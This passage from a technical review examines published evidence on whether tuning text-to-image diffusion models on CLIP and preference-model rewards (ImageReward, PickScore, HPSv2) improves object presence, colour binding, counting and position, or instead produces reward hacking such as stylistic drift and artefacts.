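The same reward worked much better on another set of prompts, which combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The images became far more faithful to the prompts during training, and the improvement carried over to "taking an exam", an activity the model had not trained on. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that the base model may have learned to associate animals doing human things with illustrations, or that LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognise. If the second explanation is right, the drift in style was a mild exploit of the scorer, though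 the content also improved.

### Four prompts tuned on ImageReward

Fan and colleagues chose four prompts to represent known weaknesses of Stable Diffusion, and used DPOK to tune a separate copy of version 1.5 on each. Every copy trained on 20,000 images that it generated, with ImageReward as the reward.

| Prompt | Their category | What a correct image requires | Change they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
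| A green colored rabbit | colour | the colour on the only named object | no more green backgrounds in place of a green rabbit |
| A cat and a dog | composition | both animals present | a higher ImageReward score |
| Four wolves in the park | count | exactly four wolves | more wolves, to match the number |
| A dog on the moon | location | a dog in the right setting | a dog where there had been an astronaut |

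"Composition" here means object presence, and "location" means the setting, not a spatial relation such as left or behind. No prompt has two colours that the model could swap. The rabbit and the wolves are still evidence that a preference reward can improve more than object presence. A white rabbit on green grass already contains both "green" and "rabbit", so a pure bag-of-words reward would have done little to move the colour to the rabbit.

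The wolf result is harder to interpret because the base model drew too few wolves, so a model that had only learned to draw more of them would also improve. Fan and colleagues show pictures for prompts outside the training set, but the counting prompt, "Four birds in the park", uses the same number. "Two wolves in the park" would have been a better test, because a model that had only learned to add animals would get it wrong. Fan and colleagues don't report the share of images with exactly four wolves.

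There is some reason to think ImageReward could help with counting. Fan and colleagues collected human judgements of generated images and checked how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image people had judged better.

| Category | Pairs | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 804 | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Location | 691 | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Composition | 13,228 | 71% | 71% | 80% |
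| Count | 1,154 | 66% | 62% | 74% |

All three scorers do worst on counting but are well above the 50% expected from guessing. ImageReward therefore gives a usable signal about number, at least for the kinds of miscount that Stable Diffusion produces, though it is wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the correct choices may come from comparisons with images that contain no wolves at all, which would be evidence that a scorer can detect wolves rather than count them.

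In the DPOK paper's human evaluation, eight raters compared sets of four images and preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and appearance. The other sets came from a model that Fan and colleagues had tuned on the same reward with supervised learning, and which also added wolves, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the tuned models beat the base model. The evidence for that consists of sample pictures and higher ImageReward scores, which the training was meant to raise.

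The reward can rise a lot simply because the right object is present. Given the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After tuning, the model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Fan and colleagues present this as removing a bias learned from the training data, and don't mention how many roses the pictures contained.

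They also tuned on many prompts at once. The ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 when they tuned on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set designed to be difficult, and from 0.22 to 0.55 when they tuned on 104 photo captions. The sample pictures from before and after tuning include one prompt with two coloured objects, "A red book and a yellow vase", but the paper doesn't report how often the colours ended up on the right objects.

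Black and colleagues later used DDPO to tune a single model on all four DPOK prompts, again with ImageReward but without a KL penalty. It reached higher ImageReward scores than DPOK on every prompt. To detect overoptimisation, they also scored the images with the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings of how good images look. They report no problem for three of the prompts, but for "four wolves in the park" the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. They call this significant overoptimisation, though not severe or unreasonably fast. At 20,000 queries the sample images still looked good.

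The aesthetics predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its lower score on the wolves prompt doesn't show that the model drew the wrong number of wolves. The score might have dropped because the wolves became malformed, because the frame became crowded, or for a reason unrelated to number. The model could even have been drawing exactly four wolves more often while the pictures got uglier. The drop therefore doesn't establish a link to ImageReward's weakness at counting, even though counting is the category where ImageReward agrees least with people.

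### CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards

Only one of the five papers reports tuning on plain CLIP similarity, and only briefly. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score rose, but image quality declined after many steps. They don't describe what happened to the raccoon or the dishes. They suggest that a powerful image-captioning model might be a better reward for text alignment, which is close to what Black and colleagues had tried with LLaVA. A captioner may well detect more than CLIP does, but the turtle example shows that a generator can learn to mislead one.

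Tuning on preference models worked better for the same prompt. In their largest run, Clark and colleagues rewarded a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The tuned model almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes, whereas the base model did so less than half the time. This is one of the few results in these papers on how often images were right, and because it concerns an action, it might seem to show that preference rewards can teach relations between objects.

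Better pictures of a raccoon washing dishes are weak evidence that the reward is sensitive to word order, because the words of the prompt nearly determine the relation. The model has no plausible picture of dishes washing a raccoon to draw by mistake. Once the picture contains a raccoon, some dishes and a sink, it is mostly right, so a reward blind to word order could have produced much of the improvement. The same is true of "a dog on the moon" and of animals riding bikes. In contrast, swapping the colors in "a red book and a yellow vase" gives a wrong picture that is as easy to draw as the right one.

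Prabhudesai and colleagues tested HPSv2 with human raters and, unlike Fan and colleagues, included the base model. Raters saw two images for the same prompt and chose the one more consistent with the text and, in a separate task, the one with better quality. The researchers collected 500 responses for each task.

| AlignProp compared with | Chose AlignProp for consistency with text | Chose AlignProp for quality |
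|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65.6% | 79.2% |
| ReFL | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| DDPO | 63.6% | 82.4% |

Tuning on HPSv2 evidently made images seem more faithful to their prompts, though it improved their appearance more. Some of the preference for the tuned images on consistency may come from their appearance, since people who find an image much more attractive might also judge it a better match. Answers to a single question about consistency also don't show whether an object is missing or has the wrong colour.

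Preference rewards made the models ignore some instructions about style. Clark and colleagues found that their mixed-reward model sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Tuning on HPSv2 alone made colours stronger and pictures less photorealistic. A prompt for a plain sketch specifies an attribute of the picture, just as "red" specifies an attribute of the book, and in these cases the learned preference overrode it. None of these papers examines whether stronger colour also makes colours spill onto the wrong objects.

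### Does a preference reward even improve presence?

A larger experiment outside the five founding papers complicates the other half of the hypothesis. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used a policy gradient similar to DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million user-written prompts. They had the tuned model draw pairs of objects, as in "an apple next to an avocado", and measured an object detector's average confidence that each named object was in the picture. For comparison, they tuned another copy of the model directly on this detection score.

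| Model | ImageReward score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.273 | 0.098 |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 |
| Tuned on the detection score | 0.304 | 0.226 |

Tuning on ImageReward nearly tripled the ImageReward score but improved detection only an eighth as much as tuning on the detector reward did. So a preference reward can rise a great deal while object presence hardly changes.

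The choice of prompts is the most likely explanation. Many of the user prompts describe one main subject followed by style words, such as a portrait of a wolf in Victorian dress, "furry fursona", by a named painter. For such prompts, most of the difference in reward between two images probably comes from style and finish, and the model gets little training in including a second object. Fan and colleagues tested their models largely on the prompts they had trained on, where a missing cat or dog would have changed the reward a lot.

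The detection score is also an average confidence, so 0.114 doesn't mean that 11% of images contained both objects. If tuning on ImageReward made objects look more painterly, the detector might have become less confident about objects that were there.

Even the detector reward measured only whether objects were present. The training prompts joined two objects with "and", "next to", "near", "on side of" or "beside", but the reward was the average confidence over the named objects, regardless of their position. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as improved compositional ability, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that the model included both objects more often or drew them more recognisably.

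### Rewards that count every detection

Rewarding a model for including an object can also change how many of that object it draws, depending on how the reward adds up detections. Clark and colleagues tuned a model on the prompt "a bowl of fruit" with a reward that summed an object detector's scores for all the strawberries it found. The bowls filled with more strawberries as training went on.

When the reward sums detector scores, each additional strawberry raises it. If every strawberry scores 0.8, one gives a reward of 0.8 and five give 4.0. Zhang and colleagues' average takes one confidence value per kind of object, so a second apple raises the reward only if it raises the detector's confidence that the image contains an apple. Neither rule is explicit in CLIP or preference models. If their scores tend to rise with the number of matching objects, tuning would produce surplus vases for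 the prompt "a red book and a yellow vase", and most GenEval categories would not penalise them. The strawberry case makes this plausible but does not show that it happens with CLIP or preference-model rewards.

Tuning can also remove an object that the prompt names. Like Wu and colleagues, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a model to leave out the books that its prompts asked for. This isn't hacking, because the reward was designed to contradict the prompt, but it shows that a reward can outweigh a plain instruction to include an object.

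In another experiment, Clark and colleagues used an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat as the reward, while prompting the model for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The tuned model kept the shape of the requested animal but gave it cat-like texture. If a scorer relies on texture, surface changes like these may raise its score while leaving the objects and their arrangement mostly unchanged. For colour binding, the equivalent would be a patch of yellow somewhere on the wrong object.

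### Near-identical images and high-frequency noise

When Clark and colleagues tuned a model on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar, high-scoring pictures. They tried to prevent this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer during training so that the generator can't rely on any one of them, but the collapse still occurred at a dropout rate of 0.95. They also tried an extra reward for differences between images in the same batch. With a large weight on this reward, the images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and they looked overly stylised.

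The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so it can't penalise pictures for different prompts when they start to look alike. Prabhudesai and colleagues give the same reason for why their images matched the prompts less well when they optimised the score too far. A scorer that uses the prompt should resist this kind of collapse, since a picture of a wolf is a poor match for "rabbit", but it may not prevent a loss of variety among pictures for the same prompt. Clark and colleagues report less diversity and less realism in models they had overfitted to HPSv2 and PickScore, both of which use the prompt.

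Loss of variety matters for binding even if no individual picture gets worse. Suppose the base model gets the colours of the book and the vase right in 30% of its pictures. If tuning narrows its output to a single composition, accuracy on this prompt becomes either 100% or zero, depending on whether that composition is right. Loss of variety also makes benchmarks less reliable, because four near-copies of a picture provide hardly more information than one.

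ReFL's characteristic failure was instead over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, meaning fine grain and spurious texture. Xu and colleagues had shrunk the reward's weight and mixed in the original denoising loss because of rapid overfitting. Zhang and colleagues took both precautions when they ran ReFL on their 1.5 million prompts, and the noise still appeared. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score of the five tuning methods they compared (1.29 on the main test prompts, against 0.85 for their own method and 0.82 for DRaFT), but human raters placed it fourth.

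Zhang and colleagues suspect that methods that differentiate the reward are more prone to hacking because following the gradient leads directly to the scorer's flaws. ReFL's result doesn't establish this, because ReFL also pushed the reward much further than the other methods did. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because it reached nearly the same reward as their policy gradient method, yet raters ranked DRaFT third and the policy gradient method first. This gives the suspicion some support, though it comes from one set of runs in which the researchers were comparing their own method with rivals.

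The noise has no obvious connection with composition. Prabhudesai and colleagues observed that ReFL made no changes "at a semantic level" and overoptimised within 14 updates. In that run, heavy tuning on HPSv2 seems to have degraded the surface appearance of the images without rearranging their contents, as one might expect when gradients reach only the late denoising steps.

### Few prompts and chosen pictures

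The turtles show that this kind of hack is possible, but none of these cases gives a usable estimate of how common it is. Black and colleagues saw overoptimisation on one of four prompts, which Fan and colleagues had picked to illustrate particular weaknesses. Even if the four had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 81%.

Authors also select which pictures to publish, which could make reward hacking look either worse or milder than it is. They choose striking failures to illustrate reward hacking and good results to illustrate their method. Black and colleagues took most of their samples from checkpoints from before the images deteriorated.

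All five methods appeared before GenEval, which may be why their authors evaluated them with the reward itself, a second scorer or an overall human preference. None of these measures would expose a model that had learned to include every vase but gave more of them the wrong colour, since it would get a higher reward and probably win the human vote as well.

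## Controlled comparisons with CLIP and preference rewards

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made it draw both named objects much more often but barely improved its colours or positions. Tuning the same model on ImageReward improved all three but made counting slightly worse. Both results come from a table in which Zhou and colleagues compare SpatialReward with other rewards. Because only the reward differs between runs, this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on compositional reward hacking.

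The table has no run on CLIPScore or HPSv2. The evidence for those two rewards comes mainly from a short student experiment and from methods that optimise a reward separately for each image without changing the model's weights.

### One model and one set of prompts

Every run used Flow-GRPO on the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations, written by GPT-4o, with groups of 24 images and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Besides the preference models, Zhou and colleagues tried two rewards that help interpret the others. TextOCR measures only whether the text in an image is correct. They also used Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, directly as a scorer.

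| Reward | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colour binding | Binding ÷ two objects | Position ÷ two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| PickScore | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ImageReward | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TextOCR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
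| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The first four columns are GenEval scores. The last two are calculated from those scores and do not appear in the paper. They estimate accuracy given presence only roughly, because GenEval uses different prompts for each category.

The results in the PickScore row seem to fit the hypothesis closely, except on counting. If accuracy given presence had stayed the same, the rise in presence alone would have raised binding from 0.58 to 0.69 and position from 0.28 to 0.33. The tuned model reached only 0.62 and 0.31.

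That shortfall is weak evidence of damage. GenEval has 100 prompts each for position and binding, usually with four images per prompt, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling noise. PickScore's gains on position and binding could therefore be due to chance, but its gain of 0.15 in presence is too large for that. The fall in the binding ratio from 0.73 to 0.66 is about 1.6 times its standard error. Even if the fall is real, it could be because the additional pictures that contain all the requested objects come from harder prompts.

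These error estimates cover only the noise from sampling images. Zhou and colleagues report only one training run per reward, and runs on the same reward with different random seeds might differ by more than this noise.

Some of the gain in presence may also have little to do with PickScore. Tuning on TextOCR, which doesn't score objects, raised the two-object score by 0.08, about half of PickScore's gain. The reason isn't clear, but some training prompts may ask for lettering on a particular object, which would require the model to draw that object as well as the words. TextOCR also raised position by 0.05, so PickScore's effect on position is no larger than that of a reward unrelated to layout.

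The Qwen2.5-VL row is a reason to treat the ratios with caution. Presence fell to 0.58 but binding only to 0.55, which would mean, implausibly, that the model got both colours right in 95% of the pictures that contained both objects. More likely, the object pairs in the binding prompts are easier to draw together than those in the two-object prompts, at least for this model. The same mismatch could distort the other ratios by a smaller amount.

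### Counting went the other way

Tuning on PickScore raised the counting score from 0.59 to 0.77, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Drawing the requested object more often can't explain much of this gain, because each counting prompt names only one kind of object and the base model already draws a single requested object in 98% of images.

PickScore may carry some information about number, or tuning may have made the objects easier to count. GenEval uses a strict confidence threshold for counting, so a model that draws separate, sharply outlined vases will score better than one that draws the same number in a blurry cluster. Human counts of the objects would distinguish the two explanations.

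The counting result makes one kind of hacking less likely. GenEval ignores surplus copies outside the counting category, so a model could raise its two-object score by filling the frame with objects. If PickScore had taught the model to do this, its counting score would probably have fallen. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) shows that surplus copies are common. Its base model scores 0.78 on two objects under the official rule, but only 0.50 under a strict rule that rejects any surplus. The official score is still the right measure of presence, which extra copies don't affect.

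With ImageReward, the counting score did fall, from 0.59 to 0.52. This could be a sign of crowding, but the drop is less than twice its standard error, and Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the wrong counts were too high or too low.

### Does BLIP explain ImageReward's result?

Tuning on ImageReward raised the position score from 0.28 to 0.70 and the binding score from 0.58 to 0.77. Both gains are far too large to be sampling noise, and the ratios also rose, so presence can't explain them.

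The underlying network is an obvious possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues group ImageReward with the fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but Xu and colleagues built it on BLIP, which did much better than CLIP on ARO's attribute test. ImageReward also processes image and text together, whereas PickScore compares separate image and text vectors. Like ImageReward, UnifiedReward processes them together and raised both ratios.

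However, the tests on fixed images don't support this explanation well. ImageReward was no better than PickScore at ranking generated layouts, and both performed at chance. The long prompts in that test might explain the discrepancy, since GenEval's position prompts contain little besides the relation. Even so, ImageReward's results as a scorer gave no reason to expect a position score of 0.70.

Qwen2.5-VL processes image and text together and made every score in the table worse, so joint processing isn't sufficient either. ImageReward and PickScore also differ in their training data, which came from different people working under different instructions. Separating the effect of the network from that of the data would take two scorers trained on the same human choices, one built on BLIP and one on CLIP.

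A general improvement in colouring could also explain the gain in binding, without the model getting any better at assigning two colours to two objects. On GenEval's prompts for one coloured object, where there are no colours to swap, ImageReward raised the score from 0.80 to 0.92. If the two objects in a binding prompt got their colours independently at those rates, both would be right in 64% of complete pictures before tuning and 85% after. The second figure is almost exactly the ratio in the table. This explanation doesn't extend to position, which has no single-object version.

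The advantage shrinks on harder spatial tasks. Zhou and colleagues also built SpatRelBench, a benchmark of about 2,000 entries that tests things like depth order and the direction an object faces.

| Reward | Complex spatial relations | 3D relations | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| PickScore | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

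ImageReward still does better than PickScore in every column, but its gains are at most 0.10, compared with 0.42 on GenEval's position prompts. The tuned model may have learned to handle short "left of" and "above" prompts without getting much better at layout in general.

There is also reason to be wary of Zhou and colleagues' table, because its scores for untuned FLUX.1-dev differ widely from those in two other papers. The table lists 0.48 for counting, 0.67 for position and 0.76 for binding. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.74, 0.21 and 0.48, and *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.74, 0.22 and 0.45. The table's FLUX row looks much more like its ImageReward row than like either of these. Different evaluation settings, such as rewriting the prompts first, could produce such a gap.

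If the ImageReward run had also used those different settings, its jump in position would be partly an artefact. This is only a suspicion, since the paper describes identical conditions for all the rewards. But the ImageReward row is the main evidence against the hypothesis, and it comes from a single run that needs repeating.

### How hard the runs pushed

Reward hacking usually appears late in tuning, and these runs may have been mild. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tuned the same base model on PickScore with the same algorithm and a KL coefficient of 0.0001. Zhou and colleagues used a coefficient 400 times as large. Their main tables don't show how far each run raised its own reward, so their PickScore model might have been tuned too lightly to make the errors that heavier tuning would cause.

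Tong and colleagues' experiment could have tested this, but they reported GenEval scores only for the models they had tuned on GenEval. Their Flow-GRPO run with PickScore as the reward raised PickScore from 21.44 to 24.02 on its test prompts. They then scored the model for aesthetics, image quality and human preference, and they report no sign of reward hacking in the images. The model's ImageReward score also rose, from 0.60 to 1.39, but preference models favor many of the same image features, so tuning on one can easily raise the score from another.

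They report a GenEval score of 0.60 for the untuned model, while Zhou and colleagues report 0.67 at the same resolution and number of sampling steps. This 0.07 difference is larger than PickScore's gain on binding or position, so scores before and after tuning need to come from the same laboratory.

### A CLIPScore run in which the reward barely moved

The Stanford students who tested CLIPScore on altered captions also used it as a reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for one epoch on the 5,600 training prompts of T2I-CompBench++. In a second run, they used their modified reward, which subtracts the altered captions' average score.

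| Model | Attribute binding | Numeracy | 2D and 3D spatial | Non-spatial | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.387 | 0.451 | 0.274 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| tuned on CLIPScore | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.288 | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| tuned on the modified reward | 0.392 | 0.437 | 0.281 | 0.788 | 0.641 |

None of the differences is significant. But the rewards stayed almost flat throughout training, so these results can't show whether binding and counting change when CLIPScore goes up, which is what the hypothesis concerns. One epoch at 36 prompts per batch is only about 156 batches, and the students blame both the short training and the noise in CLIP's scores.

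The largest gain over the base model is on non-spatial relations, but it is also the least informative because that column is scored with CLIPScore. A useful repeat of the experiment would train until CLIPScore had clearly risen, then measure whether the requested objects are present separately from whether each attribute is bound to the right object. The BLIP-VQA score in the first column doesn't separate the two.

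### Other scores by category

Few other papers break down results by type of error, and those that do usually mix rewards. The *PromptRL* table includes GenEval rows for Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, a related tuning method, and both reach 0.80 on binding. Neither row isolates the effect of a preference reward, because that Flow-GRPO model was trained on GenEval's own checks and DiffusionNFT was trained first on PickScore and then on additional rewards.

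*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) comes a little closer. It tuned FLUX with rewards that included a count reward and an HPS preference score, then checked for side effects on GenEval 2. Only attributes failed to improve, going from 67.2 to 66.9, while objects, counts, positions and verbs all got better. This fits the hypothesis, but HPS's share of those gains can't be separated from the count reward's.

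Direct preference optimisation, a different kind of preference tuning, gives mixed results on binding. It trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate scorer. Eyring and colleagues compared SDXL with a version tuned this way on more than 800,000 preferences. On T2I-CompBench, the tuned version's score rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for colour binding and from 0.56 to 0.65 for texture, but slipped from 0.54 to 0.53 for shape. These scores also rise when the model omits fewer objects, so the gains are an upper limit on any improvement in binding.

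Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO paper compares FLUX.1-dev tuned with Flow-GRPO on several reward models against their own approach, in which a preference model judges images in pairs instead of scoring each one. The pairwise version did better on both GenEval and T2I-CompBench. This suggests that how a preference model is used in training matters as well as what it has learned, although their pairwise judge was also a newer model, UnifiedReward-Think. Adding CLIP's score to HPSv2's reduced reward hacking in their runs but didn't eliminate it.

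Researchers mostly notice visual failures in such runs. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined preference rewards and prompt-consistency rewards separately and found that the failure common to the reward models was images with artefacts. Combining several rewards only partly helped. Artefacts are easy to see in a sample image, but detecting a gradual rise in swapped colours would require counting them.

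### Optimising the noise instead of the model

ReNO, by Eyring and colleagues, raises these rewards without tuning the model. It adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts. It uses generators that need only one denoising step, so each gradient of the reward passes through the network only once. For each prompt, ReNO takes 50 gradient steps on the noise and selects the highest-scoring picture produced along the way. A penalty keeps the noise close to its usual size.

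Eyring and colleagues tested each reward on SD-Turbo and measured attribute binding on T2I-CompBench. The network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from images it could already generate. The experiment therefore shows which images the reward scores highly, separately from how tuning changes the weights.

| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 |
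| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 |
| all except ImageReward | 0.689 | 0.560 | 0.701 |
| all four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 |

Each of the four rewards raised all three scores, and ImageReward raised them the most. Adding ImageReward to the other three raised the colour score by 0.094, while adding the other three to ImageReward raised it by only 0.011. This matches the order in Zhou and colleagues' table, where ImageReward also did much better than PickScore on binding.

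Part of ImageReward's lead may come from using BLIP-VQA for evaluation, because the two belong to the same family of networks. BLIP-VQA also gives lower scores to images with missing objects, so the gains from CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 could come entirely from drawing more of the requested objects. SD-Turbo has much room to improve in this way, since it draws both objects in only 51% of GenEval's two-object images.

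GenEval separates the two better, but Eyring and colleagues report it only for the four rewards together. With all the scores rescaled to the same range, ImageReward dominates the mixture with a weight of 4, compared with 1 each for CLIPScore and HPSv2 and 0.5 for PickScore. The table shows scores before and after optimisation, with the ratios again calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colour binding | Binding ÷ two objects | Position ÷ two objects |
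|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.38 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.38 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.40 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.21 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
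| FLUX-schnell | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.23 |

The binding ratio rose in all five models, which is evidence against the view that these rewards depend only on whether the objects are present. Counting also improved in all five. GenEval's colour labels come from CLIP, which is also one of the rewards, but the object counts come from a detector unrelated to any of the rewards. Position scores stayed low, however, and in three of the five models the position ratio hardly changed.

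Eyring and colleagues noticed that quite different generators reached similar scores, and suspect that the reward models' weakness at judging composition limits the scores. For position, the generators may be the greater limit. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared a model tuned with reinforcement learning against the best of several images from its base model. The best of 16 images roughly matched the tuned model on prompts that don't specify a position, but scored 34 and 39 points lower on the two types that do.

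Even a perfect judge choosing from 32 base-model images found a correct one for only 58.3% of the prompts that combined colour and position, whereas a single image from the tuned model was correct 73.4% of the time. If the base model almost never puts the book on the left, a method that only searches that model's existing images can't do much, however good the reward. This may be why ImageReward raised position scores so much in Zhou and colleagues' tuning run but so little in ReNO, though the doubts about that tuning run remain.

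ReNO's results also don't show that tuning on the same rewards would be safe. ReNO optimizes the noise for each picture separately for 50 steps and then discards it, so nothing learned from one prompt can harm the results for another. In tuning, all prompts share the weights, and a small bias can build up over thousands of updates that would not be noticeable after 50 steps on one picture's noise.

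### Pushing the reward further

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, raised the rewards much more than they did by generating ten pictures per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Their method also leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it adjusts the network's noise estimate at every denoising step as well as the starting noise. After each of ten rounds, it pulls the adjusted estimates for the early steps back towards what the network would have predicted.

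The table gives the pictures' average VQAScore over the 400 test prompts of HPSv2's dataset. VQAScore detects swapped relations far better than CLIPScore does.

| Reward | Model | No optimisation | Best of ten | Trajectory optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | SD 1.5 | 70.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | SDXL | 82.6 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| HPSv2 | SD3 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| PickScore | SD3 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
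| CLIPScore | SD 1.5 | 70.4 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| CLIPScore | SDXL | 82.6 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| CLIPScore | SD3 | 83.9 | 87.4 | 88.6 |

VQAScore rose in every case, so optimising these rewards improved the match with the prompt as measured by a better metric. CLIPScore helped most, as expected of a reward that measures only that match. The usual version of VQAScore uses CLIP's image encoder, so shared features may have added to the gain. As in Eyring and colleagues' first table, much of the improvement could come from fewer missing objects. The results can't rule this out, because VQAScore gives one number for the whole prompt and the paper has no scores by category.

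Beyond best-of-ten selection, most of the increase in reward came from something other than better prompt matching. On SD3, choosing the best of ten images raised HPSv2 from 29.7 to 32.1 and VQAScore by 1.0 point. Trajectory optimisation raised HPSv2 further to 43.8, an increase about five times as large, but VQAScore rose by only another 0.4 points, which isn't statistically significant. On GenAI-Bench, whose prompts demand more composition, trajectory optimisation gave slightly lower VQAScores than best-of-ten for both SD3 (76.7 against 77.0) and SDXL (73.6 against 74.0).

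Adjusting the early denoising steps helped more than adjusting the late ones. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted only the first half of the steps on SD 1.5, VQAScore rose from the unoptimised model's 70.4 to 76.7. When they adjusted only the second half, it rose only to 71.7, and HPSv2 hardly rose either. This fits the idea that a picture's content is largely settled early, although the method adjusts individual pictures, while ReFL and DRaFT train the model's shared weights.

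They also ran the method without pulling the estimates back towards the network's own predictions. On SD 1.5, HPSv2 rose further, from 40.8 to 44.5, but VQAScore dropped from 79.2 to 71.4, and CLIPScore ended below its level for the unoptimised images. The images became visibly noisy. A preference reward can thus keep rising while most of the improvement in prompt matching disappears. Without scores by category, however, the drop could come from objects too degraded for VQAScore to recognise rather than from colours on the wrong objects.

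## Runs with rewards that check composition directly

When the reward checks each object's colour, number and position, tuning fixes most compositional errors. With such a reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.28 to 0.98 on GenEval's position prompts. With PickScore as the reward and the same algorithm and training prompts, it reached only 0.31. The generator could therefore learn layout, and the reward held it back in the PickScore run. However, direct checks cover only what the prompt spells out, and models tuned on them tend to drop backgrounds and draw flat, simplified pictures.

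### Tuning on T2I-CompBench's own metrics

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with the metrics of T2I-CompBench as rewards. They compared DDPO with their own method, LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), which draws $K$ images per prompt and gives image $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

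Flow-GRPO and LOOP both compare images drawn for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards, but LOOP doesn't, so small differences stay small. Neither DDPO nor LOOP had a KL penalty in these runs.

The table gives scores on prompts held out from training. GORS, the tuning method of Huang and colleagues, trains the generator on its own high-scoring images.

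| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D spatial | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 | 0.458 |
| GORS, rewards from other scorers | 0.641 | 0.455 | 0.603 | 0.173 | – |
| GORS, benchmark's metrics as rewards | 0.660 | 0.479 | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.484 |
| DDPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 0.196 | 0.510 |
| LOOP, four images per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.214 | 0.542 |

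Both methods improved every score. The DDPO and LOOP figures are averages over three training runs, whose scores differed by 0.02 or less, so the gains aren't due to chance. LOOP's lead over DDPO is less clear, because four images per prompt require four times as much sampling. With two images per prompt, LOOP did about as well as DDPO.

The bigger worry is that the same metric serves as both reward and test, so a model could gain by learning the metric's quirks. The two GORS rows give a rough idea of the size of this effect. With rewards from other scorers, GORS kept 88% of its gain on colour and 81% on spatial relations, but only 58% on shape. DDPO and LOOP optimised the metrics more strongly than GORS did, so their scores may be more inflated.

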